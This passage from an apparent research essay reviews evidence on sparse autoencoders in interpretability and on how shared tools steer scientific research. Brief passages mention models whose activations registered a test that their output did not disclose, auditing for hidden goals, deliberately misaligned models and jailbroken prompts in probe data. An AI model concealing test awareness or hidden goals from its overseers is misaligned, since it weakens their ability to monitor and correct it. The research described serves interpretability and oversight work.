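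Some versions of the scores also made SAEs look better than they were. One common test replaces a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures the model's prediction loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. "Loss recovered" compares this loss with the loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 12.0 with zeros and 2.5 with the SAE (invented numbers). The SAE recovers (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95%. But raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.5 can cancel the gains from most of the model's training compute, because each further improvement takes more compute as the loss falls.

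Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The commenter leogao agreed that the loss recovered metric gave "misleadingly big numbers". Nanda thought SAEs could still be useful but wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". So leading SAE researchers were openly discussing the problem well before most of them changed course.

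Tests of SAEs on practical tasks were rare. In February 2025, 16 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, Kantamneni and colleagues could cite only three studies in which SAEs had helped with such a task, each a detailed look at a single example. They knew of only two in which SAEs had failed to help.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the first careful comparisons of SAEs with a simpler method. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with goals such as catching deceptive models, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that they could score objectively, that people cared about for its own sake, and that seemed to suit SAEs, so they chose detecting whether a user wanted the model to do something harmful, whether or not the model agreed to do it.

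The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because, with only a few meaningful latents, it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, drawn from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The team disguised some harmful ones with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also included prompts that looked harmful but were innocent, for example because they asked only how many words a passage contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and innocent requests, such as repeating a passage in capital letters. All the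 probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The team scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

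The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse because nobody had trained them on the model's own replies in conversations. The team therefore trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. It also trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The score dropped by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Because the probe was nearly perfect to begin with, the larger drop means that it ranked about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order.

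Smith and colleagues were unsure why SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or these SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better SAEs might fix, or they may have represented accidental patterns as clearly as real ones.

The comparison also leaves out some of the SAEs' help. One of the latents that best separated the two collections responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, but was not sure it would have spotted this one without an SAE.

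### A test on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might have been a bad task for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who could already use five ordinary kinds of classifier. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples, then measured how well it did on a fresh set.

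With plenty of data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. An extra option can lower performance if it sometimes wins the first comparison by luck. SAE probes brought no average improvement when data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. They also did not beat ordinary classifiers when some labels were wrong.

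They usually did worse when the type of text changed. For example, one latent almost perfectly identified English sentences containing "living room", with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A user who saw the latent labeled "living rooms" would have expected it to work in both languages.

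Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak comparison could make SAEs look good. When all the probes used only a prompt's last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When SAE probes used the whole prompt but ordinary probes still used only the last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once both could use the whole prompt. A similarly weak comparison may explain why an earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAEs on a single dataset.

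The newer designs had not helped much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared all eight and found that newer ones tended to classify text slightly better using a few latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. This suggests that more than a year of competition over reconstruction and sparsity did little to improve classification. Classification is only one use of SAEs, and the researchers did not consider their study a case against SAEs in general.

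### Steering and the choice of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering a model, which means making it include a chosen concept in its output. To steer with an SAE, a researcher fixes one latent at a high value while the model generates text. *AxBench* tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taking the concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope's own latents.

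A judge model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A fluent paragraph about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0. If the paragraph partly answered the question, it would get 2, 1 and 2, and its overall score would be 1.5.

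Telling the model to mention the concept worked best for steering, and finetuning came second. SAEs were "not competitive" at steering or detection. A much simpler method was among the best for detection. It subtracts a model's average activations on text without the concept from its average activations on text with it, and uses the difference as a detector. This requires labelled examples, but the benchmark used only 144 per concept, which a language model could write for less than a cent. Because labelled data is so cheap, SAEs lose much of their advantage when researchers already know which concept they want.

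In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They say Wu and colleagues used SAEs that already had labels on Neuronpedia, and automatically written labels may describe a latent badly. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They discarded latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. These latents steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute, but less well than prompting.

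The reply shows that at least some latents are much better for steering than their labels suggested. But Wu and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that the SAE had captured unusually well. Someone who needs to steer a model toward a particular concept may still find no good latent for it. The new labels also depended on human tags, so the method no longer works without labelled data.

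The dispute is also a small example of infrastructure steering research. Kantamneni and colleagues chose an SAE for some of their tests because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents, and Wu and colleagues reportedly did much the same. Neither team was trying to promote SAEs, but decisions about which SAEs to label still affected which ones these critics tested, and so may have affected how bad SAEs looked.

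### Changes of course at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Smith and colleagues announced with their results that they would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. Their own experiment alone would not have persuaded them, but they were also influenced by the work of Kantamneni, Wu and others, and thought that a major advance should have produced more clear successes by then. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, but still wanted to keep them as one tool among many.

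On 1 December 2025, the team published a fuller account of what had gone wrong, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made "significant tactical errors". They had hoped SAEs would make any activation interpretable, but felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* they had learned little about whether this was possible. They had made reconstruction more accurate for a given level of sparsity, without knowing what the remaining error meant or how small it needed to be.

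They now recommend proxy tasks, which give an objective measure of whether research is progressing toward its real goal. For example, one team can give a model a hidden goal and see whether another team can find it. They also recommend that researchers who start from curiosity try to show within a few weeks that what they have learned is useful.

In this account, the cause was a poor measure of progress. Nanda and colleagues also admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased toward "exciting" and "fancy" techniques. Both explanations are plausible, and neither involves downloaded SAEs. But this team built the largest public collection of SAEs, so its members are the least likely to have taken up SAEs because someone else's tools were convenient. A similar account from students who began working on SAEs in late 2024 would be better evidence about the effect of tooling.

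At Anthropic, the change was broader and came later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially", partly toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. AI systems had misbehaved in ways that required investigation, and newer models could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside.

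These reasons concern what safety work urgently needs, so they are weaker evidence about whether SAEs work than Google DeepMind's experiments. Anthropic had not abandoned SAEs either. Der, Kamath and Thompson (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* when they introduced a new variant from the company's fellowship programme.

### SAEs as a way of discovering concepts

In *Position* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that most of the negative studies tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In tasks such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model toward the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher has already chosen the concept. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not yet know which concept matters.

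One of their examples is a study of why some news headlines get more engagement than others. The researchers trained an SAE on lists of numbers representing the headlines' meanings and selected the latents that best predicted engagement. A language model then described what each latent responded to, such as headlines about protests, and each description became a hypothesis. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

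Another example comes from Anthropic's research on how models plan. A model wrote "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and then a second line ending in "rabbit". As soon as it finished the first line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggested that it had chosen the ending before starting the second line. Further experiments confirmed this. Researchers could also have used a linear probe to look for "rabbit", but only if they had already thought of that word.

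Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable SAE can still be useful for discovery. Researchers who use one to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests get more engagement can then test it by labeling headlines themselves. Testing a bad hypothesis wastes some time, but that does less harm than relying on a bad detector, which fails each time it is used. However, this check cannot reveal a concept that the SAE missed. That may be acceptable in a study of headlines, but an auditor looking for a model's hidden goals could wrongly conclude that there were none.

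The defence has some support from Nanda and colleagues, who might have been expected to reject it. They also consider SAEs powerful for discovery, and say that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. Movva, by contrast, led the headline study and so is partly defending earlier work. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think that the most important problems involve known concepts. AI safety includes problems with known concepts and problems with unknown ones. A company that wants to block requests for help with weapons knows what it is looking for, while an auditor examining a new model may not.

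Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary methods could make some of the same discoveries as SAEs. Using an SAE, they noticed that the AI text in a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing was more likely to end with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion. An SAE still has the advantage of separating many patterns, whereas a classifier combines everything it has learned into one score.

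They also preferred SAEs in such work because Neuronpedia already had software for describing latents, whereas anyone using an ordinary classifier had to collect and read the examples themselves. Some of the apparent advantage of SAEs for discovery may therefore come from Neuronpedia. A fairer comparison would give neurons and classifiers equally convenient software, then see which method produced the most true and useful findings.

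### How hard it was to move on

Tools can keep a field on a weak agenda even if they did not lead the field to adopt it. But released sparse autoencoders also made this agenda easier to criticise. All the main studies of practical tasks used them.

| Study | First published | Models | Released SAEs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, SAEBench |
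| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope, some with further training |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May 2026 | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope |

Each of these studies used Gemma 2, which strongly suggests that the release affected which model people studied. Their choice of model does not show that the release led them to study SAEs, since anyone testing SAEs in 2025 had good reason to choose a model with SAEs already available.

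Three of the four teams were based mainly at universities, and the released SAEs meant they didn't have to train their own. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their method for most Stack Exchange forums within 24 hours on a single H100 server, and for some forums on a consumer graphics card. Critics and defenders used the same SAEs, as neutral access is meant to allow.

The timing also suggests that released SAEs sped up the correction. Three large negative studies appeared within about eight months of Gemma Scope. The two earlier negative studies that Kantamneni and colleagues knew of date from autumn 2024, and one of them explicitly evaluated open-source SAEs. Researchers may have needed a year or so to start testing a new method critically anyway, but outsiders would have found this much harder if good SAEs had been available only inside the companies.

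Critics of SAEs were also able to switch to other methods. By May 2026, Kantamneni was at Anthropic and had co-led work on an alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how one copy of a model turns an activation into an ordinary written description and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery task, so SAEs now have competition there too.

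The new method still trains its models to reconstruct activations. But researchers also tested whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. That is much closer to the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind now recommends.

Neuronpedia has also changed, and now hosts a demonstration of an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. Neither the original lens nor the improved version needs a sparse dictionary. The original uses a fixed formula to translate a layer's activations into words. The formula comes from averaging, over many positions in text, how small changes in those activations would affect what the model computes later. The improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor translations.

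In January 2026, Neuronpedia also announced work with NDIF and support for NDIF's NNsight library. But the site's shift beyond SAEs is less complete than a list of new features suggests. The same announcement covered Gemma Scope 2 and SAELens, and circuit tracing, another of the site's main features, relies on close relatives of SAEs.

Replacing a tool has become much cheaper. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool was often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They worried more that people would not find the tools, and launched a public catalogue of them. If they are right, ready-made software will have less influence over which methods people choose, while websites and catalogues that direct attention may have more. Large trained artefacts will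 remain expensive as long as making them takes a lot of computing power.

Researchers could have run the decisive comparisons earlier, since linear probes were a familiar method throughout the roughly 17 months between *Towards Monosemanticity* and Google DeepMind's change of course. Bushnaq and others were questioning the main scores for a good part of that period. Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority but released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger collection than the first, later the same year. The release may reflect momentum, but it is also consistent with the team's view that SAEs were still useful to others, even if designing better ones was no longer the best use of its own time.

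Much of what the researchers learned from SAEs applies to other work on model internals. Someone who has used SAEs knows how to record activations, change them and check the effect on a model's output. Switching to linear probes or neurons is therefore easier for these researchers than leaving oncogenes would have been for the cancer researchers in Fujimura's study.

The larger loss may be the research people put off to work on SAEs. Shone and Dunlap found in November 2026 that steering a model through its own neurons, with no additional training, worked about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search. Shone and Dunlap used modern AI agents and the Jacobian lens to help choose the neurons, so nobody could have run the same experiment in 2024. But simpler versions were possible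 then, and SAEs attracted much of the effort that might have gone into them.

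## Evidence from other sciences on how tools change research topics

Researchers took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for several reasons at once, so we can't tell from their history how much a tool alone changes what people study. Economists have found clearer cases, mostly in biology, in which a tool became cheap or easy to get for reasons that had little to do with how promising the research was. In some of these cases, cheaper access brought in new people and topics, while in others, convenient materials or encouraging early results kept researchers on the same few subjects.

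### Engineered mice

Biologists study human diseases in mice with altered genes. By the early 1990s they had three main ways to make such mice. Knock-out technology deletes a chosen gene, Onco technology inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or another disease, and Cre-lox technology turns a gene off only in particular tissues. Patents covered all three. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, and the nonprofit Jackson Laboratory supplied them more or less at cost. But the chemical company DuPont, which controlled the other two technologies, wanted annual reports on users' progress, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories and claimed revenue from any commercial product. Making a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and could still infringe DuPont's patents.

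In July 1998 DuPont, the Jackson Laboratory and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed that academics could use Cre-lox mice under a simple one-page contract. They reached a similar agreement for Onco mice a year later. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) treated the two agreements as a natural experiment. They identified the article that first described each of 2,171 mice and collected the 432,083 later papers that cited those articles. Researchers who use a mouse normally cite its original article, so the citations show what people did with it. They compared the 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice with the rest, nearly all of which were knock-out mice.

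The method compares changes in citations rather than levels. Suppose annual citations to the newly opened mice rise from 10 to 12 while citations to the other mice fall by 10%, from 20 to 18 (invented numbers). Without the agreements, citations to the newly opened mice would presumably also have fallen by 10%, to 9. The estimated effect is therefore 12/9, an increase of about 33%.

The actual increase was 30%, and most of it came from people who had not used the mouse before.

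| Citations counted by | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% (weakly significant) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |
| Topic keyword | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |

The keywords are the best evidence on topics, because citations with old keywords would also have risen if the agreements had only led people to do more of the same research. The increase also lasted. After a two-year allowance for publication delays, citations were 22% higher for the first three years and 43% higher after that. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) shows the same pattern more simply, for mice first described in 1992–94. New keywords kept declining for the knock-out mice, as usually happens when a line of research ages, but rose again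 for the other two kinds.

The two agreements removed different obstacles. The Jackson Laboratory had been supplying Onco mice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so the 1999 agreement mainly removed the legal threat and DuPont's claims to revenue from later products. Cre-lox mice, by contrast, had been hard to get. After the agreements, citations to Cre-lox mice more than doubled in basic research journals and did not change in applied journals. For Onco mice, only applied citations rose significantly, by 57%. These results make sense if scarcity had been holding back exploration and the revenue claims had been holding back applications, but the Cre-lox result comes from only 28 mice.

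Some topics that were new to research on a particular mouse may not have been new to biology, because newcomers may have brought over questions they were already studying in knock-out mice. In that case, research on each mouse became more varied but the field as a whole did not. This is hard to rule out because the comparison group is so large. At the average citation rates in the data, a 30% increase for the 130 opened mice is roughly 500 citations a year, while the knock-out mice received about 40,000. Even if all of those 500 had been diverted from knock-out mice, citations to knock-out mice would have fallen by only a little over 1%.

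In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) report that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. A reduction was possible because the agreements weakened patents, which are supposed to reward people for making tools.

### Collections, cameras and census data

Biological resource centres store cells, microbes and DNA and supply them to any scientist on standard terms. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, asked whether putting a material in such a centre increases the research that builds on it. Citation counts alone would be misleading, because more important materials may be more likely to end up in a centre. But some smaller collections moved into a major centre for reasons unrelated to how much people used them, often years after the original articles about the materials appeared. Furman and Stern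 therefore compared citations to the same article before and after the move, with and without a control group of other articles.

Citations rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the statistical model. The increase was slightly larger for articles from less prestigious journals and was concentrated in later papers on more complex subjects.

Free access is only one of several reasons Furman and Stern give for why a centre might have this effect. Centres also check that materials are correctly labelled. In the 1970s, biologists discovered that a vigorous line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of widely used cell lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Scientists have good reason to want an independent check on a cell line from a laboratory they don't know, which may be why materials from lesser-known journals gained more. Centres also keep materials that nobody currently wants.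 A microbe from Yellowstone's hot springs sat in a collection for more than 15 years before it became essential to PCR, the standard method of copying DNA.

The citation increase shows that people used these materials more, but not whether they used them for a wider range of questions, so it is a weaker result than the one for mice.

Motion sensing suddenly became far cheaper for researchers after hackers opened up Microsoft's Kinect, a motion-sensing camera for games. In *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis used the hack to study who joined research teams, and found that large cost reductions partly substituted for specialists in the area and made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part. As with the mice, cheap access mattered most to outsiders, because people already working on motion sensing had the equipment or knew somebody who did.

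Access to data can have similar effects. The US Census Bureau opened secure centres for confidential data in different cities at different times, so some economists could use the data years before others. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, found that the centres increased use of the data and helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. The gain went to economists whose work could use the data, as one would expect from a resource that is equally open to everyone but more useful for some research.

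### Why researchers keep studying the same genes

Humans have more than 19,000 genes that code for proteins, and approved drugs target fewer than 10% of them. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) cites Edwards and colleagues (2011), among others, to show that scientists had explored surprisingly few of these genes since the Human Genome Project mapped them. The map was free, complete and equally detailed for well-known and obscure genes.

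In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties largely explains which genes get attention. Combined with information about related genes in laboratory organisms, these properties predict how many papers a gene has, when the first one appeared, how much NIH funding it receives and whether anyone has developed drugs against it. This evidence is predictive, not experimental, and some of the properties may also make a gene more important. But importance is unlikely to explain all of the pattern, since having a close relative in mice or flies is probably a better sign that a gene is easy to study than that it is important.

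Available materials, such as mice, affect which genes scientists study. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply, and with fewer ethical constraints, if mice have a counterpart. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that human genes with a mouse counterpart entered the literature 2.6 years earlier than those without one, and that researchers were about 27% more likely to have explored them before 2000.

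Many genes remain understudied even though modern experiments can measure thousands at once, so researchers no longer have to choose one in advance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (2024) notes that earlier research found these genes to be frequent hits in such experiments, so the instruments do detect them. The shift towards familiar genes happens when researchers summarise and write up their results, and later studies don't reverse it.

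The same thing seems to have happened early in the pandemic. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) compares the genes that appeared in the COVID-19 literature with those that genome-wide data had linked to the disease. Scientists still ignored genes in the second group unless they had already studied them more than other genes before the pandemic. The comparison was early, and follow-up studies take time, but genome-wide experiments had rarely guided later research on other diseases either.

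These experiments come closer than almost any other tool to treating all research topics equally. But the people who worked with the results knew more about some genes than others, could explain those genes to reviewers, and probably had the materials to follow them up. This suggests that even a neutral tool may not have neutral effects on what gets studied.

### When a promising result stops the search

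Hoelzemann and colleagues studied a different cause of narrowing, in which a published result leads everyone to search in the same place. They call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. In their account, the group ends up worse off even though everyone behaves rationally.

In one of their examples, five researchers each choose one of five projects in each of two successive periods. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Nobody knows a project's value until someone tries it, and then everyone does. Researchers who choose the same project each get its full value.

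An untried project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. If nobody knows anything at the start, the researchers spread out and try all five. They have a 67% chance of finding at least one project worth 15. In the second period they all move to the best project found, which is worth about 11 on average. Each researcher expects about 14.6 in total.

Suppose everyone knows from the start that one of the projects is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it twice gets 12. A researcher who explores alone expects 3.6 in the first period. There is a 20% chance that this finds a project worth 15, which the researcher can choose again in the second period. Otherwise the researcher can switch to the project worth 6, so the second period is worth 7.8 on average. The total is 11.4, slightly less than 12. So nobody explores or finds a project worth 15, and everyone is about 2.6 worse off than if they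 had known nothing.

The information itself isn't harmful. If four of the researchers agreed to try the four unknown projects, each explorer would expect a total of about 14.9 and the fifth researcher more than 17. But any explorer could raise their expected total to about 16.4 by taking the safe project while the others explored. Everyone benefits from what an explorer learns, but the explorer gives up some expected payoff to learn it, so rational people explore too little.

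The effect occurs only when there is a result good enough to copy but well short of the best, and when major discoveries are fairly rare. If the chance of a project worth 15 rose to 30% and the chance of a worthless one fell to 60%, exploring alone would be worth 13.8 and people would explore.

To test whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment with 180 participants in Vienna. Groups of five searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds over two periods, and the gems they found determined their pay. In some rounds they began with no information, while in others everyone could see what one mountain contained.

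Showing a group a ruby, the middle prize, reduced the group's earnings by about 5% compared with no information. The share of hidden mountains the group explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds with at least one diamond it was 56% less likely to find one. Showing a topaz made no significant difference because people avoided that mountain. Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain became worthless if more than three people chose it, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings but still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only one person could profit from each mountain, seeing a ruby had no significant effect on exploration.

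The researchers then looked for the same pattern in genetics. A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare condition with extremely low HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. That gene drew attention for years, and scientists found the real cause, a different gene, only in 1999. Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, had only weak early leads. Scientists searched more widely and found its cause earlier, in 1991, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

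Two diseases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues examined 5,519. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and classified diseases by the best gene found by 2000. Diseases whose best early gene was of medium value were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak early genes, and their breakthroughs came 1.7 years later. The paper's introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years. After a medium-value discovery, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by 24% relative to the average. This shows steering more clearly than displacement, because scientists could still have explored as many new genes in total if the number of papers grew.

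Diseases with a medium-value early gene might differ from the others in ways that also make breakthroughs harder. To address this, the team used the fact that scientists tend to study genes shared with mice first, whatever the disease. For some diseases, more of those genes happen to be medium-value (7 of 27 for Tangier disease, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome), so whether a disease gets a tempting early result is partly chance. An analysis based on this chance variation gave a result in the same direction.

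I put less weight on this step than on the laboratory experiment, because a disease with many moderately relevant genes may have no single decisive one.

The team partly answered this by looking only at diseases for which scientists had found a high-value gene by 2019. Breakthroughs still came later for the diseases where early evidence had pointed to a medium-value gene.

The effect also depended on the number of researchers. A medium-value early gene reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest principal investigators, but made no significant difference among the quarter with the most.

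### Datasets in machine learning

Machine learning has no comparable natural experiment, but it has good records. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020 in 133 areas of the field, such as image generation and sentiment analysis. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. An area with five datasets would have this coefficient if their shares of use were 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

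Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period, after adjusting for the size and age of each area. Concentration grew less in language research, where people also made more datasets of their own. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

A shortage of alternatives doesn't explain this, since researchers kept making suitable datasets while their colleagues used the famous ones. In the median area, 62.5% of the distinct datasets in use were made for that area's own task, but papers used datasets from other tasks about 58% of the time. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.5% of papers tested their methods on data made for that task.

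Koch and colleagues point out that some concentration is healthy, because a field needs common tests to compare methods. Their data show a trend but not its cause. The data do show that adding more open resources may not make research more varied if researchers benefit from using the same resource as everyone else.

### What separates broadening from narrowing

Open terms of use clearly helped broaden research with mice, but openness alone doesn't explain the broadening, because the human genome map, the published gene findings and most of the popular datasets were open too. Opening a resource broadens research when lack of access was the obstacle, but it does little about other obstacles, such as reviewers who expect a familiar benchmark.

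Another possibility is that general-purpose tools broaden research and data about particular objects narrow it, but this fits the Kinect better than the mice. The Kinect is a cheap motion sensor that can serve many kinds of project. Each mouse has a particular alteration, yet researchers still found new questions to ask with it. The mice and the Kinect are alike in that neither shows a researcher which project will succeed. An early gene finding does, and so does a benchmark, because it shows which methods currently score best.

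| Resource | Openly available? | Shows what looks promising? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered mice (Murray and colleagues) | After 1998–99 | No | More new users and topics for each mouse |
| Kinect (Teodoridis) | Cheap after the hack | No | More specialists from other areas |
| Biological collections (Furman and Stern) | Yes | Only that a material is genuine | More follow-on research |
| Early gene findings (Hoelzemann and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Fewer new genes explored per paper |
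| Mouse counterparts of human genes (Hoelzemann and colleagues) | Varies | No | Earlier attention to the genes that have them |
| Benchmark datasets (Koch and colleagues) | Mostly | Yes, for methods | Growing concentration, cause unknown |

The mouse counterparts are the exception. They don't show which genes matter, but they still steer researchers towards the genes they make easier to study. So a tool can steer research without providing any information about payoffs, as long as it helps with some subjects more than others.

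Cheaper engineered mice increased the variety of research on each mouse, while the convenience of mice concentrated research on the genes that mice share with humans. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of variety. Murray and colleagues counted the topics that people studied with a given tool. Hoelzemann and colleagues counted the alternatives that people explored, including those the convenient tool didn't help with. A popular tool can easily increase the first count and reduce the second. For the same reason, a long list of projects that use Inspect or TransformerLens is good evidence that the tool is flexible but poor evidence that it hasn't steered the field.

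Newcomers also explain part of the difference. They did most of the new research on mice, and outsiders benefited from the Kinect. People who had built a career on certain genes had reasons to keep writing about them. But newcomers broaden a field only if they bring their own questions. Many who joined the oncogene bandwagon Fujimura described were newcomers, and they came to work on the same theory as everyone else.

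### How far the findings apply to AI safety

In AI safety, the closest match to the mouse agreements would be better access to the internals of leading companies' models. Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had given up projects for lack of access, much as DuPont's terms had turned biologists away. Another software library for small open models would probably have less effect, because anyone can already study those models.

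SAEs are more like an early gene finding than a lab mouse. In autumn 2023, researchers had a promising public result, and nobody knew whether anything better existed. If the streetlight account is right, many people would have followed that result even if they had needed to write all the software themselves, and few would have wanted to spend time and resources trying something else. This is a third explanation for the rise of SAEs, alongside tools and mentors, but it assumes that SAEs were a medium-value discovery, which people still dispute.

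The streetlight effect was strongest for diseases with few researchers, and AI safety is also a small field. Many agendas have only a handful of people, so one encouraging result could redirect a large part of the effort. The small number of funders could make this worse if they all back the same result. But a funder can also pay some people to explore while others follow the best current lead, which the five researchers in the example could not do. A funder with twenty grants can spread the risk that a biologist takes personally when studying an obscure gene.

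AI develops so quickly that both the benefits and the harms of shared tools may be smaller than in other sciences. The effect of opening up access to mice was still growing more than four years later, and few AI models remain interesting for that long. Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2 had a successor for Gemma 3 within about a year and a half. Resources tied to one model may therefore have too little time to attract outsiders with unexpected ideas, but they also have less time to keep a field on the same topics. Libraries and test frameworks that work with each new model last longer, so their influence, good or bad, probably does too.

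The lack of an agreed measure of success is a bigger problem. Participants in the experiment could recognize a diamond as soon as they found one, and geneticists can eventually check a gene's importance by seeing whether it leads to a drug. AI safety researchers may not be able to tell a very good agenda from a lesser one for years, and might leave the better one because its early results look ordinary. Economists who tried to repeat these studies in AI safety would have to rely on citations, as Murray, Furman and their colleagues did, but a fashionable agenda can be cited often even if it is useless.

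Biological collections are valuable partly because they check materials before sending them out. By contrast, researchers could download SAEs with labels for thousands of latents well before anyone had shown that SAEs trained on untrained networks could score almost as well on the usual metrics. AI safety repositories could test each artefact against such controls and publish the results next to it, which would give newcomers a better idea of what they were getting.

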